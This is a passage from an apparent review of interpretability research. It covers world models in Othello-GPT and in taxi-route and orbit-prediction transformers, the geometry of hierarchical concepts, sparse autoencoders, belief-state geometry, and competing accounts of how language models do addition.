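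Othello-GPT may have had little choice about how to compute the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board once per move would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight. A transformer also can't feed the finished board from an earlier move back into its first layer. It has to work out the whole position from the list of moves in a few parallel steps, and many approximate rules that correct each other may be close to the best available method. The claim that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves is well supported. But even if these limits explain why the network doesn't update the board by the rule for capturing discs, an account that says it does still describes a procedure that nobody has found in it.

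Geiger and colleagues say that what an internal state represents depends on both its causes and its effects. Editing the model's internal board tests the effects, but tracing the neurons that produce it reveals causes unlike those in a human player.

### Directions from an impossible map

We can also test, without looking inside a model, whether its behaviour follows the rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that the usual check, whether the next move is legal, is too easy to pass. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

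Their own tests apply to any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, which computer scientists call a deterministic finite automaton. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is legal after only one of the histories, the model should allow it after that one and not the other. A single next step may not reveal the difference, so the tests look at longer continuations.

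Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. They represented the street map as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

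| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current intersection decoded correctly | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Score for treating the same state alike | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Share of real differences between states recognised | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid journeys without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid journeys with 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid journeys with 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
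| Valid journeys with 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

For the last three rows, the team replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a possible route to the destination. The performance of the models trained on shortest routes collapsed after a few detours, even though a probe could usually decode the current location from them on ordinary journeys. Their training data had no examples of a driver taking a wrong turn and recovering, so information about the location was little help once they left the usual routes.

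The team also tried to draw the map implied by each model's directions. They fixed the intersections in their true places, used real streets wherever possible, and added a new street only when a journey required one. The map for the random-walk model contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. About 20% of its journeys in this exercise were invalid, but random errors don't seem to explain the result. When the team added errors to correct journeys at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. The drawing doesn't show anything inside the network, which may not contain a single map.

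The random-walk model is a problem for the simplest reading of these results, because it handled detours very well despite its impossible map and its score of 0.50. That score comes from a strict test of whether the model treats the same state alike. For two histories that led to the same state, the team sampled 30 continuations after one, and the model failed if it rejected any turn in any of them after the other. If each continuation had 50 turns and each turn had an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disagreement, the model would fail about 53% of the time. A score of 0.50 could therefore come from rare inconsistencies, although scores of 0.05 and 0.10 suggest more serious ones.

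When Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games scored 0.98 for treating the same board alike and at least 0.99 on both measures of telling boards apart. It also completed at least 96% of games legally at every detour rate they tried. It follows the rules of Othello almost perfectly, but that doesn't show that it applies them by a general procedure, since this same model's neurons seem to follow hundreds of local rules.

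A version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on the test of whether a model treats the same board alike, and only 5% of its games remained legal when the team replaced 10% of its moves. Expert players avoid many legal moves, so predicting their games requires less knowledge of the full rules. This version also trained on only about 112,000 games instead of 20 million. The taxi models suggest that variety matters as well as quantity. The model trained on routes with traffic had about ten times as many journeys as the one trained on shortest routes, but it did no better after detours.

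Chess models may have a weaker connection than Othello-GPT between the board they represent and the moves they predict. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary chose legal sequences of moves to make a model break the rules. It succeeded often enough to show that none of the models was close to reliable, whatever the training data or method. Linear probes for the board also had only a limited causal connection with the models' predictions. So although editing the board representation worked in Othello-GPT, it may not work in other models, even those trained on another board game.

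### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Kepler predicted planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths. Newton explained the ellipses with gravity, the same force that makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

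They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had organised its predictions around this law, it should have learned the new task easily, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different one to the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The strange formulas are a sign that no simple law fitted the predictions, and the network probably doesn't compute anything like a cosine of a cosine.

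Vafa and colleagues gave the model two true force values from each test system, because a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass and so isn't enough to determine the force. This left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried systems of two bodies with similar masses and got another wrong formula. A simple method that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time, but its task was much easier because it didn't have to extract them from a list of positions.

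This test measures what a model can readily learn next, not what it computes while predicting orbits. That difference also matters for the same team's Othello results. They gave boards random labels of 0 or 1, trained models further on 100 examples at a time, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board received the same prediction. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, almost the same as an untrained one at 0.708. It was also worse at telling different boards apart, especially boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that such models recover "enough of" the board to choose a legal move.

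Their other results are more favourable to the world model. When they trained the same transformer to predict which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Training on moves had therefore produced information that helped with a new question about the board. The test with random labels used only 210 openings, all made from the same ten moves in different orders, so it may have exposed a weakness that matters less in ordinary games.

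*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure on orbits to how the model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token embeddings with an R² of about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly have computed distances or the forces that depend on them.

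Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could see:

| Past positions available | Decoding the force (R²) | Decoding the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would, while one given only two positions seems to work out the force, as Newton would. The first predicted orbits more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training a network only to predict may therefore favor fitting a curve over learning the deeper law.

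The result for two positions is less surprising than it looks. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, then over a short interval Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Suppose a planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull gives it an acceleration of (−1, 0), which shifts that point to (0.980, 0.199), the correct next position on a circular orbit. A network that predicts the next position accurately from the previous two has to make this correction somehow, and the correction is proportional to the force, so we should expect a probe to find it.

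Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they showed that the force is present in the network but not that the network uses it. Researchers could settle this with the test Li's team applied to Othello, by editing the force inside the network and checking whether the predicted orbit bends by the amount Newton's law requires.

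## Concept hierarchies and belief states found in a model's geometry

Researchers can look inside a network for something exact, such as an Othello board or the force on a planet. Most of a language model's knowledge is less exact, but much of it is about categories, such as the fact that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. If the arrangement of the model's vectors matched such a hierarchy, researchers could use it to identify some of the relations between the model's concepts as well as the concepts themselves.

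### Kinds as corners and inclusion as a right angle

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed such an arrangement for the last step of a language model. At that step, the model compares its final activation vector ℓ with an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. A larger inner product makes the token more probable:

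P(y) = exp(ℓ · g(y)) / (the sum of exp(ℓ · g(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Before measuring anything, the team whitened the output vectors, which means they centred them on zero and rescaled them to vary equally in every direction. A matching change to ℓ keeps the model's probabilities the same.

The theory starts from what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to ℓ should make animal words more probable without changing the odds between any two of them. If it also favoured mammals over birds, it would be a mixture of "animal" and "mammal". From this requirement, the team proved that the animal vector must be perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Here is an example in three dimensions:

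animal = (0, 0, 4)

mammal = (3, 0, 4)

bird = (0, 3, 4)

The step from animal to mammal is (3, 0, 0), and its inner product with the animal vector is 0, so the two are perpendicular. The step from mammal to bird, (−3, 3, 0), is also perpendicular to the animal vector. The step between animal and mammal is not perpendicular to the mammal vector (their inner product is 9), and this difference shows which concept includes the other.

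Suppose "dog" has the same vector as mammal, "owl" has the same vector as bird, and "oak" is at (0, 0, 0). Adding a quarter of the animal vector to ℓ raises the inner products for "dog" and "owl" by 4 each and leaves the one for "oak" unchanged. This multiplies the odds of "dog" against "oak" by about 55 but doesn't change the odds of "dog" against "owl".

The theory predicts that the kinds of a thing form the corners of a shape called a simplex. Mammal and bird, both at the same height, are the two ends of a line segment. Adding fish would make a triangle, and a fourth kind a tetrahedron.

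Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy of categories. They estimated vectors for 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts, using 70% of each concept's words. On a scale where a concept's words should score 1 and other words 0, the other 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. Related concepts, such as mammal and bird, also had similar vectors. Both results disappeared when the team shuffled the output vectors among the tokens. The results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

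In another test, the team added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to ℓ. This raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so the odds for a particular pair of words could easily change by a factor of three. The test also reveals little about how the model computes its answer. The last step consists of inner products, so the change follows from the vectors by arithmetic, whatever the input text.

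### Right angles among nonsense categories

The most serious criticism is that these right angles appear almost automatically. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) ran the same code on other categories. Words for joy scored around zero along the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to score below zero. Five nonsense categories, each made of about a hundred unrelated objects, also produced right angles and simplexes. The animal categories still produced them when the team replaced the model's output vectors with random ones.

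Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two of them averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 for Gemma-2B. Whitening brings the vectors even closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make them all exactly perpendicular.

Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, with perpendicular vectors of length 1. We invent a category called "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a kind of blegg called "lant" that contains only a. If each concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, then

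blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)

lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The inner product of blegg with lant is ⅓, and so is the inner product of blegg with itself. Blegg is therefore perpendicular to the step from blegg to lant, just as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. This follows from putting a on both lists and has nothing to do with what the tokens mean. (The critics' own version adds the vectors instead of averaging them, and the relation then fails.)

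Park and colleagues ran two controls relevant to this criticism. In one, they replaced each concept's true parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from 0. Lee and colleagues point out that this result is largely trivial. If a child vector c is perpendicular to a random vector r, the inner product of c − r with r is −|r|², which can't be 0. If c and r have equal length, the cosine is −0.71.

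The other control is better. The team drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines stayed close to 0 for the real vectors but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. We should expect roughly that from meaningless categories, since averaging over such samples gives a cosine of −0.24 if all the token vectors are perpendicular and the parent has twice as many words as the child. The real vectors don't show this shift because words of one kind have something in common, which any large sample captures.

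The model's output vectors therefore group words by kind. The best evidence is that the vectors worked for words left out of the estimate and that related kinds had similar vectors. The right angles add little to this evidence. Park's dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), still maintains that orthogonality encodes hierarchy.

The theory also covers only a model's last layer, and the method handles only concepts whose words are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) addresses both limits with a linear map from a child concept's activations at an earlier layer to its parent concept's activations at a later one. The map works for pairs such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player". In the paper, recovering or steering the parent counts as weaker evidence than showing that an edit is consistent with the rest of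 the hierarchy. For example, an edit that makes Babe Ruth a violinist should also make him a musician.

### Inclusion among mathematical concepts

Mathematics is a good place to test whether vectors represent inclusion, because definitions determine which concept includes which. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) studied 97 mathematical structures in four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each concept's vector was the average activation on texts about the concept, minus the average over all the concepts.

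Concepts that were close in the network of definitions had similar vectors, but the vectors didn't show which concept included the other. If they did, a text about a structure would score higher on a more general structure that includes it than on an unrelated one at the same distance. This happened in 49% to 55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. A text about the specific concept would also score higher on the general concept than a text about the general concept scores on the specific one. This happened for 54% to 59% of pairs, which is also no better than chance after allowing for uncertainty. The estimator from the WordNet study didn't help, and the vectors it produced didn't have the predicted right angles.

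The models' activations nevertheless contained the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe on them to judge statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on near misses, such as the false statement that the six ways of rearranging three objects form an abelian group. They do form a group, but in an abelian group the order of operations makes no difference, and here it does. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion-parameter one, even for structures left out of its training. With word counts instead of activations, it did so only 20% of the time.

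The problem was the method of averaging. Gangloff computed new vectors from the activations at the token that names x in questions such as "Is x a c?", and subtracted the average for objects that are not examples of c. On held-out objects, these vectors ranked examples of c above other objects 82% to 89% of the time. As with the "black" and "white" labels in Othello-GPT, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model lacked a relation it represents quite well.

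### Gaps in a sparse autoencoder's list of concepts

A researcher who computes concept vectors has to choose the concepts first. Sparse autoencoders are attractive because they produce a list of their own. In the standard version, an activation vector h goes through two steps:

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The entries of z, called latents, measure how strongly each direction in the dictionary is present, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training reduces |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …). The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that keeps most latents at zero. Researchers then label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

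Hierarchies cause trouble for this method. Suppose a model's activation for a mammal is (3, 0, 4), as in the earlier example. A sensible dictionary would contain the direction (0, 0, 1) for "animal" and (1, 0, 0) for what distinguishes mammals from other animals. Reconstructing the activation then takes latents of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. Another dictionary keeps "animal" but replaces the second direction with (0.6, 0, 0.8), which is the direction of the mammal activation itself, so it needs only a single latent of 5. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but training favours the second because its penalty is lower.

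The "animal" latent is now zero for mammals, though it still responds to other animals. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues named this problem feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs part of the general concept. They found it in a real language model, where a latent for words beginning with S did not respond to "short" because a latent for that particular word represented its first letter instead. Looking at the texts that activate a latent won't expose the mistake, because the label fits all of them and the missing cases are in texts where the latent is zero.

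Park and colleagues suggest a dictionary that lists "animal" together with the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and to "bird". This may help because these directions are easier to separate than the full concept vectors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which picks one direction, subtracts its contribution and then picks the next, so it could remove "animal" before finding the step to "mammal".

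Even without absorption, the list depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Some of these latents captured information that the smaller dictionary had missed, but others were more specialised versions of latents it already had, so the larger dictionary was not just the smaller one with additions.

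The team then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary, to see whether those directions had parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Some latents in a large dictionary are combinations like this, so adding more latents doesn't lead to a list of basic concepts. Leask and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a canonical set of units, and advised researchers to choose a size that suits the task or look for another method. The directions may still be useful, but a dictionary alone is weak evidence that a model divides its knowledge the same way.

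### A fractal predicted before training

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used a theory of prediction to calculate the shape that a network's activations should form, then trained the network and checked whether its activations formed that shape.

The theory concerns sources that produce tokens while moving between hidden states. One simple source produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. Someone who knows the rules but joins partway through can only assign a probability to each state. The theory calls this set of probabilities a belief state, and each new token x changes it according to

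η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing x while moving from one particular state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The simple source gives these results:

| Digits seen so far | Next is 0 | Next is 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
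| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

After "0, 1" and after "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The two belief states still differ, because "1, 1" can follow "1, 0" but can never follow "0, 1". A network that merged them would predict the next digit just as well but might do worse on the one after it.

A belief state over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For some sources, the belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on one such source and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional final activations to the predicted points. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal.

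Because the regression was fitted to the predicted points, the team had to rule out that the regression itself had created the fractal. They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared for the other 80%. It also emerged gradually as the network trained. When they kept the same points but shuffled which input each one belonged to, the fitted map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map couldn't produce the fractal from just any pairing of activations and points.

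This source is still a fairly easy case because its next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that predicts the next token well must carry equivalent information. A harder source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. The team recovered them from the activations of all the layers together, though not from the last layer alone. The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

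Predicting the shape beforehand makes this better evidence than noticing a pattern afterwards. Suppose a thousand different patterns would each impress a researcher, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing by accident. If the patterns occur independently, the probability that at least one appears by accident is about 63%, compared with 0.1% for a single pattern chosen beforehand.

A prediction made in advance is strong evidence only when its success would be unlikely if the theory were wrong. Park and colleagues also derived their right angles before measuring them, but nonsense categories had right angles too. The belief-state theory meets this standard much better, since it assigns a particular point to each input sequence and the shuffled control failed.

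Later work has applied the theory to sources made of independent parts. If a source has three parts with three states each, a joint belief covers 27 combinations and so needs 26 numbers, but separate beliefs about each part need only six in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers represent the beliefs separately.

Ordinary language is much harder to study this way, because nobody knows its hidden states or can calculate the right shape beforehand. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for groups of latents that form simplexes. Latents may also form a simplex because each covers part of one ordinary variable, without representing any mixture of possibilities. Both the predictive tests and an intervention supported the belief-state interpretation in only one group, and the paper treats its findings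 as preliminary.

### Geometry inherited from the data

Word2vec is a much older and simpler method that gives each word a vector based on how often pairs of words appear near each other. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that this is enough to produce a geometry of kinds. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to occur together more often. For a small tree of organisms, the strength of this tendency at a distance of d steps was about

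f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

"Flower" and "tree" are two steps apart, through "plant", and so are "bird" and "fish", through "animal". A plant word and an animal word are four steps apart, through "organism". The formula gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 at two steps and 0.014 at four. Word2vec in effect takes the table of these values for all pairs and finds its eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table only stretches or shrinks. The amount of stretching is the eigenvalue, and patterns with larger eigenvalues account for more of the variation between words. The four words alone give the following:

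| Flower, tree, bird, fish | What the pattern separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing | 2.16 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | Plants from animals | 2.11 |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | Flowers from trees | 1.80 |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | Birds from fish | 1.80 |

The broad division comes before the narrow ones, although the calculation used only distances. Nava and Wyart proved that this also happens in larger regular trees, and found the pattern in word2vec and Gemma 2B's output vectors. Their statistical model also reproduced the nearly right angles between parent vectors and the steps to their children. They conclude that this geometry need not reflect any special mechanism for handling hierarchies.

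How often two words occur near each other can't alone show which concept includes the other, because "dog" occurs near "animal" exactly as often as "animal" occurs near "dog". This fits Gangloff's finding that concept vectors reflected distance but not inclusion. Word statistics from the same texts reproduced the distances at least as well as the models did.

Co-occurrence seems to affect other linear representations. Lee and colleagues report that a study of two language models found linear representations for relations whose members often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for those whose members appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives.

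Training matters too. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, considered a network that sees red and blue squares and circles. If the network represents shape linearly, the step from circle to square should point the same way for red objects as for blue ones. The cosine α between the two steps measures this, with 1 meaning that they are parallel. For a two-layer network without nonlinear functions, they proved that training ends at

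α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

In this formula, νₓ measures how much particular combinations of shape and colour matter in the inputs, relative to shape itself, and ν_y measures the same thing for the outputs the network has to learn. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6. If the network has to output shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the two steps end up parallel, however mixed the inputs are. Whether a representation is linear depends on the network's design as well as the data and the task. Extra layers increase α, while nonlinear functions reduce it. Removing some of these functions from Gemma 4 helped probes work in new contexts.

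Gemma's output vectors help determine every token it produces, so their structure can belong to the model even if it comes from the data. But if word2vec has the same geometry, that geometry can't be evidence that a language model reasons with the hierarchy. Word statistics are therefore a useful baseline, and two of the findings clearly exceed it. One is Gangloff's probe for true mathematical statements, which failed on word counts. The other involves a source that produces two random bits and a third that compares them. No two of its tokens are correlated, so counting pairs would reveal nothing. The transformer must have combined information from several tokens to distinguish the 36 belief states. The regression shows that it distinguished them, but not whether it used anything like the theory's updating rule.

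## How language models add: four accounts of one skill

Most language models learn to add from ordinary text, without being built specially for it. Addition is useful for testing explanations because its rules are known exactly and because a chatbot can also describe how it got an answer. In the example here, the model reads 36 + 59 and has to produce "95" as the next token, without writing down any working.

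### The method the model described

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum and then for its method. The model replied with the procedure taught in schools:

6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1

3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95

This account works for every sum, so it matches the model's outputs whenever the model is right. It is also a good description of what the model knows about addition, and a child could learn from it. But it comes only from asking the model, which doesn't test the model's internal steps. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate process in training shapes the circuits that do the adding. The explanation therefore doesn't have to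 match what the circuits do.

### Two paths to 95

The same team used an attribution graph to trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of 30 million features. Most of these features are inactive on any one input, and they are often easy to label. The team then recorded which active features influenced which others in producing the answer "95", and removed the unimportant ones.

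The graph showed two main paths. One estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other path worked out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

The traced method and the schoolbook method both get the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums, but they get the 9 in 95 differently. The schoolbook method adds 3, 5 and the carried 1, while the traced method uses the rough size of the whole sum, so it has nothing to carry.

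The memorised table has a mathematical explanation. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature responded directly to the inputs 6 and 9, and also to 7 and 8, because both pairs give a sum ending in 5. Its totals for these two pairs add up to the same amount as its totals for 6 and 8 and for 7 and 9, so at least one of those wrong pairs would also activate it. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the results.

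Anthropic researchers tested the graph by changing the model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path broke down but the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This supports the claim that the paths are separate. The answer 98 alone doesn't rule out carrying, though, since it is the correct answer to 39 + 59, which also carries a 1.

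A more decisive experiment would make the model treat 59 as ending in 0 without changing its estimate of the number's rough size. A model that adds by carrying would compute 6 + 0 = 6 and 3 + 5 = 8, and answer 86. A model that uses the two traced paths would combine "near 92" with "ends in 6" and answer 96.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model got its answer in the conversation where it described carrying, and found the same features as before. The feature for 6 and 9 was active well beyond sums written with a plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, the sum of 1959 and 36. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the model has a reusable step for adding last digits.

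The team didn't report what share of the model's addition the two paths explain. They got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's computation. The graphs copy the model's attention patterns without explaining them, and contain "error nodes" for whatever the replacement features don't capture. The team still doesn't know how the model detects that something like a citation requires a sum.

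### A bag of rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons, mainly in Llama3-8B, with further tests on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They began with interchange interventions on single components, to find the ones that affected the answer. For addition in Llama3-8B, they needed only six attention heads together with the MLP layers. They measured how well this circuit explained the model as

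(score of the circuit − score with every component averaged) / (score of the full model − score with every component averaged)

The score is the model's preference for the right answer relative to its preference for its top answer. "Averaged" means the team replaced a component's activations with their average over many arithmetic problems. The circuit scored 0.97 for addition on problems that the full model answered correctly.

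The attention heads copy information about the two numbers to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that most neurons followed a simple rule. For example, one was active when the sum was between about 240 and 270, and another when either number left a remainder of 2 after division by 5.

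None of these rules can do the sum alone, but several can pick out the answer together. Here is a simplified example for 36 + 59, in which each rule gives one vote to every number that fits it:

| Possible answer | From 90 to 100 | Multiple of 5 | Odd | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **95** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 97 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The team matched 91% of the most important neurons for each type of arithmetic to rules like these. This figure is somewhat generous, because a neuron counted as following a rule if the problems it responded to most, or helped with most, overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule covered. The team also wrote the list of possible rules by hand and included many overlapping ranges, which gave each neuron many chances to match.

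The best evidence comes from removing neurons. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

The 0.97 shows that the team found the right components, but it doesn't show that the rules explain 97% of the model's addition. The circuit in that test still contained complete MLP layers, including any computation the rules don't describe. About 9% of the important neurons followed no recognisable rule, and the team could only partly explain the model's mistakes. They expected the model to fail on problems where too few rules applied, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than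 the ones it got right, though the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J in detail and checked some of their results on Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a number a corresponds roughly to

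helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

C is a table of weights that converts these nine values into an activation vector. With one circle, the numbers would form a helix, like a coiled spring, because they go round as they move along a line. The models have four circles that share one line. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point.

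To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, as in the clock procedure for modular addition:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The last two digits are 95 |

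Adding numbers along a straight line leaves little room for error. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, with an R² of 0.997. Adding along that line gave the right result for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. A small error along the line is enough to turn 95 into 94 or 96, and the circles help separate these neighbours.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum such as 20 + 59 and replaced the activations at "20" with the helix formula's version of "36". At the best layer, this raised the score for the answer to the new sum, in this case 36 + 59, by an average of 7.21. Using the actual activations for "36" raised it by 8.34, so the formula recovered about 86% of the effect. A general-purpose compression with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order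 had almost no effect.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for 36 and 59 to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, 95, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. The model still solved 80% of the problems when only about 1% of the neurons were kept. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of that performance.

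The paper doesn't explain how the model gets from the helices for 36 and 59 to the helix for 95, which is the step that most needs explaining. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities behind the clock procedure, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, which may use other methods as well. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5.

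### Which accounts can be true together?

These are different models studied with different tools, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku could add by a method that GPT-J doesn't use. All of these models represent a short number as a single token, whereas a model that reads 36 as "3" and "6" needs extra steps to combine the digits.

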